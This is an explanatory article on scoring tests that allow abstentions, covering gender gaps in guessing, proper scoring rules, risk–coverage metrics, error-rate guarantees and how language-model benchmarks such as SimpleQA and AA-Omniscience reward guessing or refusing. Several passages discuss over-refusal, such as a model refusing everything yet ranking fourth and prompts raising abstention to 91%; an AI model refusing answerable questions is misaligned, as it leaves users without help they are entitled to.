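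Risk aversion explained only part of the difference between men and women, less than half according to the published version of *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*. Men and women who knew the same amount were about equally confident in their answers. Among people with the same confidence and the same attitude to gambles, women were still about a third more likely to skip a question. People also treated questions differently from gambles. When they were about 30% sure of an answer, both sexes skipped less than half the time, although most of them had refused the 30% gamble.

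Whatever the reason for the blanks, they made the score a worse measure of how much history people knew. Among people who got the same number right when they had to answer everything, women scored 0.47 points out of 20 lower than men when they could skip questions. That is only about a tenth of a standard deviation, but it put women nearly five places lower in groups of about 150. The difference was no longer statistically significant once Baldiga controlled for the number of skipped questions.

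Participants in that experiment earned only 50 cents a point. The stakes were much higher in Chile, which removed the penalty for wrong answers from its national college entrance exam. Coffman and Klinowski (2020), in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap in test scores*, found that the change reduced a large gender gap in skipping. The change also narrowed the gender gap in scores, mainly among high performers and in mathematics, social science and chemistry. Daniel Tannenbaum, whose work Baldiga cites, used data from the autumn 2001 mathematics SAT to argue that skipping could explain up to 40% of the gender gap in scores.

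Two other studies found much smaller effects on results. Akyol, Key and Krishna, in VoxEU, used answers from Turkey's university entrance exam to estimate how sure candidates had to be before they would answer. Each question had five options and a wrong answer lost a quarter point, so the break-even probability was 20%. Able men skipped a question unless they were at least about 26% sure of an answer, and able women unless they were at least about 27% sure. The two groups therefore differed only on questions where their best option had a 26% to 27% chance of being right, and skipping one of those lowers the expected score by only about 0.08 points. In simulations with other penalties, or none, the share of men among the top scorers hardly changed.

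In *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, Perrone and Funk (2016) ran a field experiment on the final microeconomics exam at a Spanish university. More than 500 students took part, and the researchers randomly varied which questions carried a penalty for a wrong answer. Women did better than men on questions with and without the penalty, and their lead was larger on those with it. Risk aversion affected how students answered but not their overall scores.

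These findings are compatible if candidates differ in how far their thresholds for answering lie above the break-even point. In Baldiga's experiment, the riskiest gamble people accepted had an average winning chance of 39% for men and 43% for women, about twice the break-even probability of 20%. The Turkish candidates' thresholds were much closer to the break-even point, perhaps because an exam that decides university places gives people good reason to learn the best strategy. The size of the bias therefore depends on the candidates, and an examiner can't assume it will be small.

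Rewarding blanks instead of penalizing errors doesn't avoid the problem. In *Brave Boys and Play-It-Safe Girls*, Iriberri and Rey-Biel used about 10,000 mathematics tests in which errors always scored 0, while a blank earned nothing on half the questions and one point on the other half. Girls left more questions blank than boys when blanks earned a point. In another field experiment that Baldiga describes, Michał Krawczyk presented the same exam question as a chance either to gain or to lose points. The wording didn't affect how often students answered, and women skipped more than men under both versions.

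Removing the penalty altogether may not stop people from skipping questions. In a 1991 study, Ben-Shakhar and Sinai found that girls in Jerusalem skipped more questions than boys even when wrong answers carried no penalty and the instructions told everyone to guess. Examiners who want no blanks may have to require an answer to every question, as Baldiga did in the later part of her experiment.

### Precision against fairness

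The argument for keeping a penalty is that it can make a test more precise. In the Turkish simulations, raising the penalty from 0.25 points to 1 improved the selection of abler students about as much as lengthening the exam from 45 questions to 70. With a penalty of 1, answering raises a student's expected score only if the chance of being right is above 50%, so many guesses that are worthwhile under the traditional penalty no longer are. The simulations in *Efficient Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests* also suggest that the traditional penalty is badly chosen. Formula scoring and plain counting of right answers measured ability about equally well, but either would need about 30% more questions to match a rule with an efficient mark for blanks.

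Both results come from models of how candidates behave, and these models may miss some reasons people skip. A higher penalty also makes differences in attitude to risk affect scores more. If one student answers when she is at least 55% sure and an equally knowledgeable one waits until she is 70% sure, the cautious student skips questions where her chance of being right is 60%. With a penalty of 1, she scores an average of 0.2 points less on each of those questions than if she had answered.

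Budescu and Bar-Hillel recommend counting only right answers, because this discourages blanks and is less sensitive to differences in people's motives and in how well they judge their own uncertainty. Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Attali (2004) call formula scoring "irrational" in *Scoring and Keying Multiple Choice Tests*. The College Board dropped the SAT's penalty for wrong answers in March 2016. Much of the research on skipping predates that change, but the timing alone doesn't show that the research prompted it.

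For an exam meant to measure knowledge, the case against penalties is stronger than the case for them. Nobody acts on a candidate's answer to a history question, so a wrong answer does no harm that a penalty could reflect. A pharmacy's program is different because someone will take the medicine, so a penalty has a purpose even if it makes the score a less pure measure of how well the program reads.

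### Scoring every threshold at once

A single penalty works best when all the answers serve the same purpose. But a language model that answers medical questions may serve both a novelist checking a detail, who is happy with a 60% chance of being right, and a nurse, who needs 99%. Any one threshold would be wrong for at least one of them. The tester can instead ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct and score that figure against every threshold in turn.

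Let *c* be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let *r* be the stated confidence. At threshold *t*, an answer scores *c* − *t* and an abstention scores 0. Stating *r* amounts to answering at every threshold below *r*, so the total is

∫₀ʳ (*c* − *t*) d*t* = *rc* − *r*²/2.

The Brier score is (*r* − *c*)² = *r*² − 2*rc* + *c*², and *c*² equals *c* because *c* is either 0 or 1. Rearranging gives

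*rc* − *r*²/2 = ½*c* − ½(*r* − *c*)².

The total is therefore minus half the Brier score plus a term, ½*c*, that depends only on whether the answer was correct.

Ten thresholds are enough to illustrate this: 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. Someone who states 70% answers at the seven thresholds from 5% to 65%, which add up to 2.45. She scores 7 − 2.45 = 4.55 if she is right and −2.45 if she is wrong. Dividing by ten gives 0.455 and −0.245, exactly what the formula gives for *r* = 0.7.

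She does best by stating her real chance of being right, because overstating or understating it leads to bad decisions at some thresholds. If her real chance is 60% and she states 70%, she answers at thresholds between 60% and 70%, where she loses *t* − 0.6 on average. Over that range the losses add up to 0.1²/2 = 0.005. She loses the same amount by stating 50%, because she then abstains at thresholds between 50% and 60%, where answering would raise her expected score. The loss grows with the square of the misstatement, so small misstatements lower her expected score very little.

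Baldiga's method for measuring confidence uses the same principle. She told participants that a robot might answer each question for them, and that its accuracy was equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. They had to state the accuracy below which they would rather use their own answer. Someone who states *r* keeps her own answer when the robot's accuracy is below *r* and otherwise gets the robot's answer. Her chance of a correct answer, averaged over the robot's possible accuracies, is therefore *rc* + (1 − *r*²)/2, which is the threshold total plus a half.

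### Choosing how much each threshold counts

Other proper scoring rules weight the thresholds unequally, a general result that Moon attributes to Schervish (1989) and to Ehm and colleagues (2016). For an answer that is either right or wrong, the designer picks a weight *w*(*t*) for each threshold, and the score is

∫₀ʳ (*c* − *t*) *w*(*t*) d*t*,

plus, if needed, a term that depends only on *c*. If the real chance of being right is *p*, raising the stated confidence slightly above *r* changes the expected score at a rate of (*p* − *r*)*w*(*r*). This is positive when *r* is too low and negative when it is too high, so the best report is *p*, whatever the weights. The weights must not be negative, and they must be positive throughout the range if every misstatement is to cost something.

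The logarithmic score has the weight 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)). Multiplying this by *c* − *t* and setting *t* = *r* gives a rate of change of 1/*r* for a correct answer and −1/(1 − *r*) for a wrong one, which are the slopes of ln *r* and ln(1 − *r*). The weight is 4 at a threshold of 50% and about 101 at 1% and 99%, so the logarithmic score is very sensitive to forecasts close to certainty.

A designer who knows roughly how people will use the answers can choose weights to match. Suppose users' thresholds are spread evenly between 50% and 90%. The matching weight is 1/0.4 = 2.5 across that range. An answer given with 70% confidence then scores 0.2 if right and −0.3 if wrong. All reports below 50% score 0, so a test-taker who is 30% sure gains nothing by reporting exactly 30%.

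Exams can use such scores too. Bickel's *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education* (2010) describes multiple-choice exams in which students assign a probability to each option instead of marking one. These probabilities give the examiner more information than a tick or a blank, but Akyol and his co-authors warn that such scoring rules are often hard to use effectively.

Risk aversion is also a problem. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who is 75% sure that a project will succeed and receives 100 × (1 − Brier score). An honest report of 75% earns 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, an average of 81.25. A report of 50% earns 75 either way. A sufficiently risk-averse analyst prefers the certain 75 and reports 50%, although the rule is proper for anyone who cares only about the average.

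An organiser who knows exactly how the analyst values money can adjust the payments to make honesty the best choice again, but organisers usually don't know this. Liu and Saona mention that the organiser could instead offer a chance of winning a fixed prize. A report that earns 81.25 points on average would then give the analyst an 81.25% chance of the prize, compared with 75% for the safe report. Since the only outcomes are winning the prize or not, even a cautious analyst should choose the higher chance. Baldiga's robots work for risk-averse people for the same reason, because an answer is either right or wrong and the stated confidence affects only the chance that it is right.

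### When a penalty leads to too many refusals

A heavy penalty can favour a system that is too cautious to be useful. For example, a program might face 1,000 questions and know that it has a 95% chance of answering correctly on 600 of them, an 80% chance on 300 and a 40% chance on the last 100. The table gives its expected results if it answers everything, skips the hardest group, answers only the easiest group, or answers nothing.

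| Questions answered | Correct | Wrong | Score at *L* = 1 | Score at *L* = 9 | Score at *L* = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 850 | 150 | 700 | −500 | −14,000 |
| 900 | 810 | 90 | 720 | 0 | −8,100 |
| 600 | 570 | 30 | 540 | 300 | −2,400 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a penalty of 1, the program should answer 900 questions, and with a penalty of 9, it should answer 600. Skipping those 300 questions avoids 60 errors but gives up 240 correct answers. With a penalty of 99, the program would score best by never answering, but nobody would want to use it. People who get too many refusals may also turn to a less careful source or make their own guess, and the score includes neither effect.

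But the penalty is a judgement about how the program will be used. A penalty of 99 means that one wrong answer does as much harm as 99 right ones do good. If that is true of a prescription reader, the pharmacy should leave the reading to people until the program improves. If it seems absurd for a trivia app, the app needs a lower penalty. Abstentions that cause harm should lose points too. If a correct answer scores 1, an error −9 and an abstention −1 instead of 0, the confidence threshold for answering falls from 90% to (−1 + 9)/(1 + 9) = 80%.

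This reply is persuasive when someone knows how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer, as a pharmacy might. It's weaker for a general-purpose language model, whose developer can't know what every user will do with an answer. There it makes more sense to spread the weight over many thresholds, or to publish a risk–coverage curve, which plots the error rate among the answers given against the share of questions answered.

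Frequent refusals can also come from the wording of the prompt rather than the penalty. Moon tested small open language models with a stated threshold of 75%. Adding one line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. These models barely responded to the threshold itself, so lowering the penalty would probably have done little to make them more useful.

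Errors in the answer key limit how high the penalty can usefully be. Suppose the key is wrong on 6.49% of questions, as in MMLU, and a test-taker who knows every answer can't tell which ones. She scores 0.9351 − 0.0649*L* per question on average, which is negative once *L* exceeds about 14.4, so above that penalty she would do better to leave every question blank. A penalty of 14.4 corresponds to a threshold of 93.5%, the share of questions on which the key is right.

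## Comparing classifiers that refuse different shares of cases

In machine learning, selective classification means using a classifier with a reject option. The classifier answers a case if its confidence score reaches a cut-off and otherwise refuses it.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses a confidence score that most neural networks already produce. The network's last layer gives each category a positive number, with the numbers adding up to 1, and the highest number is the score. Chow's rule would set the cut-off using the penalties for errors and refusals, but Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that these are often hard to state, as with a self-driving car that hands control back to its driver.

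### Eight right out of ten, or four out of four

Suppose two systems are given the same ten cases. System A answers all ten and gets eight right. System B answers four, gets them all right and refuses the other six.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 40% |
| Selective accuracy | 80% | 100% |
| Total score at *L* = 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Total score at *L* = 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Total score at *L* = 3 | 2 | 4 |

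B has the higher selective accuracy, but with an error penalty of *L*, A scores 8 − 2*L* and B scores 4. A is therefore ahead at a penalty of 1, B is ahead at 3, and they tie at 2. If A also got B's four cases right, the systems differ only on the other six, where A had four right answers and two errors. At a penalty of 2, the four points A gains on those cases equal the four it loses.

Selective accuracy leaves out those six cases, so a developer can often improve it just by raising the cut-off. A and B could be the same classifier with different cut-offs.

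### Ranking and calibration

Raising the cut-off helps only if right answers tend to have higher confidence scores than wrong ones. A classifier can rank its answers well in this way but be badly calibrated, or the reverse. A classifier that gives every case the same score may be calibrated, but its scores give no basis for refusing one case rather than another. Another might give 99% to every answer it gets right and 98% to every answer it gets wrong. It would be far too confident in its wrong answers, but a cut-off of 98.5% would remove them all.

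Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, show that correcting a classifier's probabilities usually does little to improve how it ranks cases by confidence. If a correction turns 99% into 95% and 98% into 10%, the cases stay in the same order, so selective accuracy at any given coverage doesn't change. The most widely used correction, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before converting them into probabilities, which can reorder cases slightly. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, temperature scaling improved calibration but left selective performance largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks improved the ranking more, because it changed which cases ranked highest.

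Calibration matters when an operator calculates the confidence cut-off from the penalty for an error. An operator who instead chooses the cut-off by testing different values on cases with known answers needs only the ranking of cases by confidence.

### The risk–coverage curve

A risk–coverage curve shows the results for every possible cut-off. System A's curve comes from sorting its ten answers from most to least confident and calculating the selective risk (the share of answered cases that are wrong) as each answer is added.

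| Rank | Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Errors so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.97 | right | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.95 | right | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.92 | right | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.88 | wrong | 50% | 1 | 20.0% |
| 6 | 0.85 | right | 60% | 1 | 16.7% |
| 7 | 0.80 | right | 70% | 1 | 14.3% |
| 8 | 0.74 | right | 80% | 1 | 12.5% |
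| 9 | 0.65 | wrong | 90% | 2 | 22.2% |
| 10 | 0.55 | right | 100% | 2 | 20.0% |

Plotting the last column against coverage gives the curve. With a cut-off of 0.90, the system answers only the first four cases and behaves exactly like system B.

The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) summarizes the curve in one number, and lower is better. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) computes it as the average of the selective risks at all ranks, which is 0.106 here. Joining the points with straight lines and measuring the area from 10% to 100% coverage gives 0.096. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) divides that area by the width of the coverage range, which brings the figure back to 0.106. The versions converge as the number of cases grows, but they aren't interchangeable in small tests.

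With the same eight right answers, a perfect ranking would put both errors last, for an area of 0.031. The remaining 0.075 comes from imperfect ranking. Subtracting the perfect ranking's area still leaves some effects of accuracy, so this "excess" area isn't a pure measure of ranking either.

The left end of the curve is unreliable because it is based on few answers. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) advises against interpreting the risk when a system has answered fewer than 50 cases.

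### The case against the area, and a replacement

An error among the most confident answers raises the selective risk at nearly every coverage, and most at low coverage, where the risk is averaged over few answers. In a ten-case test, an error in the most confident answer adds (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10)/10 = 0.293 to the AURC, while an error in the least confident adds 0.01. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that the AURC gives far too much weight to a few confident errors.

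A proposed measure, the generalized risk, divides the number of errors among the answered cases by the number of all cases, answered or not. The area under its curve is called the AUGRC. An error at rank 1 adds 0.10 to the AUGRC, and the amount falls by 0.01 with each rank, to 0.01 at rank 10. The table shows the difference for three more systems. It also includes a measure of ranking, which is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence.

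| System | Ranks of the errors | Accuracy | Pairs in the right order | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 and 10 | 80% | 50% | 0.303 | 0.11 |
| D | 5 and 6 | 80% | 50% | 0.149 | 0.11 |
| E | 4, 5 and 6 | 70% | 43% | 0.259 | 0.18 |

E makes more errors than C and ranks its answers worse, but the AURC puts E ahead. The AUGRC puts C ahead. It can't reverse the order as the AURC does, because it always improves when either accuracy or ranking improves and the other stays the same. It is also easy to interpret, as the share of all cases that the system answers wrongly, averaged over all levels of coverage.

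Traub and colleagues found a similar reversal on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. One system was more accurate than another and ranked its answers better, but had the worse AURC because of a handful of confident errors. Those errors were on photographs that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so the AURC may have penalized the system partly for mistakes in the labels.

Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six sets of images, using both the AURC and the AUGRC. Switching from the AURC to the AUGRC changed which scores made the top three on five of the six sets. Both rankings were fairly stable when they resampled the test cases 500 times, so these changes are unlikely to be due to chance.

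When the two areas rank systems differently, that doesn't show which ranking is right. But the AUGRC has the further advantage that it ranks systems by their average penalty score across all coverages, whatever the penalty. Under the penalty rule, a system that answers a share *c* of all cases and gets a share *g* of all cases wrong has a score per case of (*c* − *g*) − *Lg* = *c* − (1 + *L*)*g*. Averaged over all coverages, *c* contributes the same amount for every system, so the ranking depends only on the average of *g*, which is the AUGRC.

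The usefulness of that average depends on the range it covers. A hospital that plans to automate only the easiest fifth of its cases, for example, has good reason to worry most about confident errors. In such situations, Traub and colleagues suggest measuring the area for only the relevant part of the curve.

Some newer papers use the measure. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports both areas. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) uses the AUGRC to test image classifiers on deliberately altered images. It finds that the classifiers most accurate on these images were often comparatively weak at ranking their errors.

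### Guaranteeing an error rate

An operator may care only about keeping the error rate below, say, 5%, rather than about the whole curve. She could try cut-offs on a labelled sample and take the lowest one with an error rate below 5%. But the sample might contain unusually few errors by chance, so Geifman and El-Yaniv add a safety margin.

The operator chooses a target error rate and a small probability δ that the guarantee fails. For a cut-off at which the system answers *m* cases in the sample and gets *k* wrong, the method finds the error rate *b* at which *k* or fewer errors would have had a probability of only δ:

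Σ (*m* choose *j*) *b*ʲ (1 − *b*)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ, summed over *j* = 0, …, *k*.

If the true error rate were higher than *b*, seeing this few errors would be even less likely. When *b* is below the target, the algorithm tries a lower cut-off, so that the system answers more cases; otherwise it tries a higher one. Each extra cut-off it tries is another chance to be misled by luck, so the algorithm divides δ by the number of search steps, about 13 for 5,000 cases.

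With no errors in the sample, the equation reduces to (1 − *b*)ᵐ = δ. At δ = 0.05, System B's four right answers give an upper limit of 53% on its error rate, so it could still get half its answers wrong despite its perfect record. To guarantee an error rate below 5% at the same δ, a system needs at least 59 answers without an error, even if the operator tests only one cut-off.

On CIFAR-10, Geifman and El-Yaniv set a target error rate of 1%, with at most a 0.1% chance (δ = 0.001) that the true rate would exceed it. The classifier answered 78.6% of about 5,000 new images and got 0.92% of those answers wrong. On CIFAR-100, a harder task, it answered only 21% of images with a target of 2%.

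However, the 99.9% confidence that Geifman and El-Yaniv attach to the CIFAR-10 result looks too high. They report a limit of 0.99%, but their figures imply about 31 errors among 3,911 answers in the labelled sample. With those counts, the formula gives a limit of about 1.3% at δ = 0.001, or about 1.5% after dividing δ among the search steps. A limit of 0.99% corresponds to a confidence of roughly 88%. This doesn't affect the method or the error rate they measured on new images.

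Guaranteeing a classifier's error rate can take a lot of labelled data. Gogulapati tested five confidence scores with many cut-offs and three sample sizes, 315 combinations in all, and wanted 95% confidence in all of them at once. To meet that standard, guaranteeing an error rate below 5% takes at least 171 answers without an error. With a sample of 250 images, two of the five scores couldn't support the guarantee at any cut-off.

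With 1,000 images, the classifier using the score with the highest guaranteed coverage at that target answered 84.8% of the test images and got 2.05% of those wrong. Gogulapati warns against confusing the target (5%), the calculated limit (at most 5%) and the error rate observed in the test (2.05%). A safety margin usually keeps the observed rate well below the target, but it also makes the classifier refuse more cases. His results come from one network trained once on one set of images, so the five scores may rank differently elsewhere.

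In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) set confidence cut-offs for language models by matching the error rate in a labelled sample to the target, with no safety margin. With Ministral 8B, a small model, the error rate on new biomedical questions stayed well above strict targets. One of their confidence scores measures how well the model's answers agree when it is asked the same question several times. This fails when the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. Adding a second score, trained to recognize correct answers from the model's internal signals, brought the error rate closer to the target. Part of the original excess may be an artefact, because Phillips and colleagues assign a system that refuses everything the error rate it would have had without refusals.

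A guarantee about errors also doesn't ensure coverage, since a system can satisfy it by refusing nearly every case, as Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certify or Refuse*. They therefore require a minimum coverage as well, and their procedure declines to certify a system when it can't support both guarantees.

### When the data shift

The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the labelled sample. Suppose an X-ray program misreads 1% of sharp images and 21% of blurred ones above its cut-off. If the sample comes from a hospital where 5% of the answered images are blurred, the overall error rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 21% = 2%. At a hospital with an older scanner, half of the answered images might be blurred, and the same program with the same cut-off would have an error rate of 11%. A larger sample from the first hospital wouldn't have revealed the problem.

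Such a change in the inputs is called covariate shift. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats that then has to recognize paintings of them. Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on increasingly distorted photographs, and on cancer images from a hospital that hadn't supplied the training data. As the distortion grew, selective accuracy fell further below what a perfect ranking would have achieved. The classifiers made confident errors more often, so refusing the least confident cases helped less.

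A shift in the data can also change which system is best, so a developer who chooses using familiar data can end up with one that performs worse after the shift. In the tests by Traub and colleagues on the same collection of cancer images, a score that the network learned during training tied for first among the 13 on familiar data, with an AUGRC of 0.003. On the shifted data it came eleventh, with an AUGRC of 0.124. The network's highest output, the simple score that Geifman and El-Yaniv used, moved from ninth to joint second, although its AUGRC also rose, from 0.008 to 0.091.

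Unlabelled cases from the new source can help, because they show how the inputs have changed and how many the system would answer. Liu and colleagues use them to check coverage, and check errors using labelled cases from the old source, reweighted to resemble the new one. This works only with assumptions about the shift, and Liu and colleagues prove that knowing only a limit on how much more common any type of case has become is not enough for a general guarantee. When they tried to extend a guarantee from one set of reading-comprehension questions to another based on news articles, their procedure did not certify the system.

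### A penalty, a fixed coverage or the whole curve

The result of a comparison can depend heavily on which of these numbers is reported. Systems C and D, for example, have the same accuracy and the same AUGRC but differ on other measures. The penalty scores below assume that each system uses its best cut-off.

| Report | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| Total score at *L* = 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Total score at *L* = 9 | 0 | 4 |
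| Selective accuracy at 40% coverage | 75% | 100% |
| Selective accuracy at 90% coverage | 89% | 78% |

A fixed penalty suits a tester who knows the relative harm of errors and refusals, but the score alone doesn't show how many of each a system made. Systems A and B both score 4 at a penalty of 2, but A gives its users two wrong answers, while B refuses six cases that its staff must handle. Publishing coverage next to the score makes this difference visible.

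Selective accuracy at a fixed coverage suits an operator with limited staff, such as a clinic whose doctors can review 60% of its scans and need a program to handle the other 40%. Fixing the coverage stops developers from raising their scores by refusing more cases, but the result doesn't show how systems compare at other coverages or whether a system would reach the chosen coverage in use. A tester can rank all the test cases by confidence and keep the top 40%. A clinic's scans arrive one at a time, so it needs a preset cut-off, and one that gave 40% coverage in the test may give 25% or 60% at the clinic.

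The whole curve is the most informative report when the tester doesn't know how people will use the system. It doesn't show where the developer has set the cut-off or whether the confidence scores are calibrated, so it helps to mark the cut-off on the curve and report calibration separately. Reducing the curve to an area loses more information. In an experiment in *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), one method's area looked favourable, but it was the wrong choice for an operator who needs 80% coverage, because it did better at 50–70% coverage and worse at 80%.

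All three reports treat errors as equally harmful unless the tester gives different cases different penalties. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) varied the penalties across 15,000 questions and compared 20 language models. GPT-5.6 Sol got 75% of the answerable questions right and Gemini 3.6 Flash got 62%, but Gemini's overall score was 0.82 and GPT's was 0.73, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemini avoided more of the errors with high penalties and refused far more of the questions that had no proper answer. However, language models estimated the harm of each error, and the test favours cautious models because half of its questions called for a refusal. GPT-5.6 Sol might be more useful for a service whose users mostly ask answerable questions.

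## Reading language-model benchmarks that report abstentions

Some language-model benchmarks count abstentions separately from errors, but their publishers turn these counts into very different headline figures. A reader can see what a figure rewards by working out how likely the model must be to get a question right before answering it, rather than leaving it blank, would improve the figure. With a fixed error penalty, the break-even formula gives that probability. With other measures, the probability can depend on how the model did on the rest of the test.

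### SimpleQA's F-score

SimpleQA's F-score combines two shares: correct answers out of all questions, and correct answers out of attempted questions. It is their harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower of the two. If there are *N* questions and the model attempts *A* of them and gets *C* right, then

*F* = 2 / (*N*/*C* + *A*/*C*) = 2*C* / (*N* + *A*).

Suppose the model attempts one more question and has a probability *p* of getting it right. On average, *C* grows by *p* and *A* grows by 1, so the guess raises the F-score if

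2(*C* + *p*) / (*N* + *A* + 1) > 2*C* / (*N* + *A*).

Multiplying out leaves *p*(*N* + *A*) > *C*, or *p* > *C*/(*N* + *A*), which is half the current F-score. The measure therefore rewards less likely guesses when a model's score is lower. A guess needs more than a 40% chance of being right to raise an F-score of 0.8, but only more than 10% to raise an F-score of 0.2.

Jason Wei and colleagues warned in their 2024 SimpleQA paper that the F-score encourages a model to guess whenever it is at least 50% sure. A guess improves the expected F-score if its chance of being right is more than half the model's current F-score, so the threshold is never above 50% and is much lower for most models. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) credit Wei and colleagues with an alternative: averaging 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and a chosen penalty for an error. This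 sets the same threshold for every model.

GPT-5-mini attempted 36.8% of SimpleQA's questions and got 16.0% right, so its F-score was 2 × 16.0/(100 + 36.8) = 0.234, ahead of o4-mini's 0.209. Guessing would have raised its F-score only on questions where its chance of being right was above 11.7%. When Kalai and colleagues told it to guess, slightly less than 11.7% of its extra answers were right, so its F-score fell only to 0.220 even though its errors more than tripled.

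The F-score also gives mixed results for the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tried on four leading models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. The F-scores can be calculated from the published averages. In the table, "right" and "wrong" are shares of all questions, before and after the check.

| Model | Right | Wrong | F-score | Share of withdrawn answers that were right |
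|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.71 → 0.72 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.51 → 0.54 | 19% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.50 → 0.48 | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.44 → 0.44 | 23% |

A developer using the F-score would adopt the check for GPT-5, reject it for Grok 4 and see no real difference for the other two. Of the answers Grok 4 withdrew, 29% were right. That is above half its F-score, so withdrawing them lowered the score, even though it avoided 32 errors for every 13 correct answers lost. With an error penalty of 1, the check improves all four scores, because fewer than half of the withdrawn answers were right.

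Unlike selective accuracy, the F-score gives almost no credit to a model that answers one easy question correctly and skips the rest. On SimpleQA, that model would score 2/4,327, or about 0.0005.

### How AA-Omniscience scores a blank

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025 with 6,000 questions in 42 topics, from taxation to software libraries. Jackson and colleagues used GPT-5 to write the questions from authoritative sources and to filter out ambiguous or easy ones. Models have to answer from memory, without searching the web. The models are told that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how large the penalty is. A model that answers only when it is at least 90% sure follows these instructions, but gives up an average of 0.2 points each time it skips a question on which it is 60% sure.

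Another language model sorts the replies into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, and the correct answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" is partially correct, while "28.0" is incorrect. The main measure, which Artificial Analysis first called the Omniscience Index and now calls the Net Score, is

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions.

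This is an error penalty of 1, so the threshold is 50% when an answer can only be right or wrong. Partially correct answers score 0, like abstentions, so a vague answer can be a low-risk way to hedge. A reply with a 30% chance of being correct, a 50% chance of being partially correct and a 20% chance of being wrong gains 0.1 points on average. Kalai and colleagues note that Anthropic also used a net score in its report on Claude Opus 4.6. They consider the net score's 50% threshold arguably better than accuracy's 0%, but not right for every use.

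The benchmark's hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions that the model didn't answer correctly:

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

Suppose a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right and 100 wrong, and leaves 400 blank. Its rate is the 100 wrong answers divided by the 500 questions it did not get right, or 20%. If it answers one of the blank questions and gets it wrong, the rate rises to 101/500, or 20.2%. If it gets the question right, the rate also rises slightly, to 100/499, because the denominator shrinks by one. Guessing therefore can't lower the rate, however likely the guess is to be right.

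Learning can make the hallucination rate worse for the same reason. If the model learns the answers to 300 of the questions it left blank and makes no new errors, its hallucination rate rises from 20% to 100/200, or 50%, while its Net Score rises from 40 to 70. The rate falls when a model learns an answer it used to get wrong, provided it leaves some other questions blank.

Accuracy, the hallucination rate and the Net Score are linked. If the first two are written as fractions, then

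Net Score = 100 × (accuracy − hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)),

so a reader who has any two of them can work out the third.

### The launch results

Artificial Analysis' launch announcement for *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to give a correct answer. Among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested, only Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 scored above zero, and the best score was 4.8. The researchers tried the questions on leading models and selected them to be hard, so the finding doesn't show that most models are usually wrong in everyday use.

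Accuracy and the hallucination rate were each misleading for some models. GPT-5, at a high reasoning setting, tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. It was therefore wrong on about 49% of all questions and had an index of about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, 26%, but an accuracy of only 16%. It was wrong on about 22% of all questions (0.26 × 84%), more than it answered correctly, so its index was about −6.

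A model that refused every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues regard this as a limitation and suggest that a later version could lower the penalty to 0.5, which would reduce the threshold to a third. But if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, fourth place is fair, because people would have been better off without the answers from the 33 models ranked below it. A lower penalty is justified only if wrong answers do less harm than that. No model actually refused every question. The most cautious attempted 42% of them, and every other model attempted at least 65%.

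### The rankings in October 2026

Artificial Analysis now uses version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed the 600 questions it had already published and those that had become too easy, corrected others and added new ones. It warns against comparing scores across the two versions.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a Net Score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, and Carbon is next with 11%.

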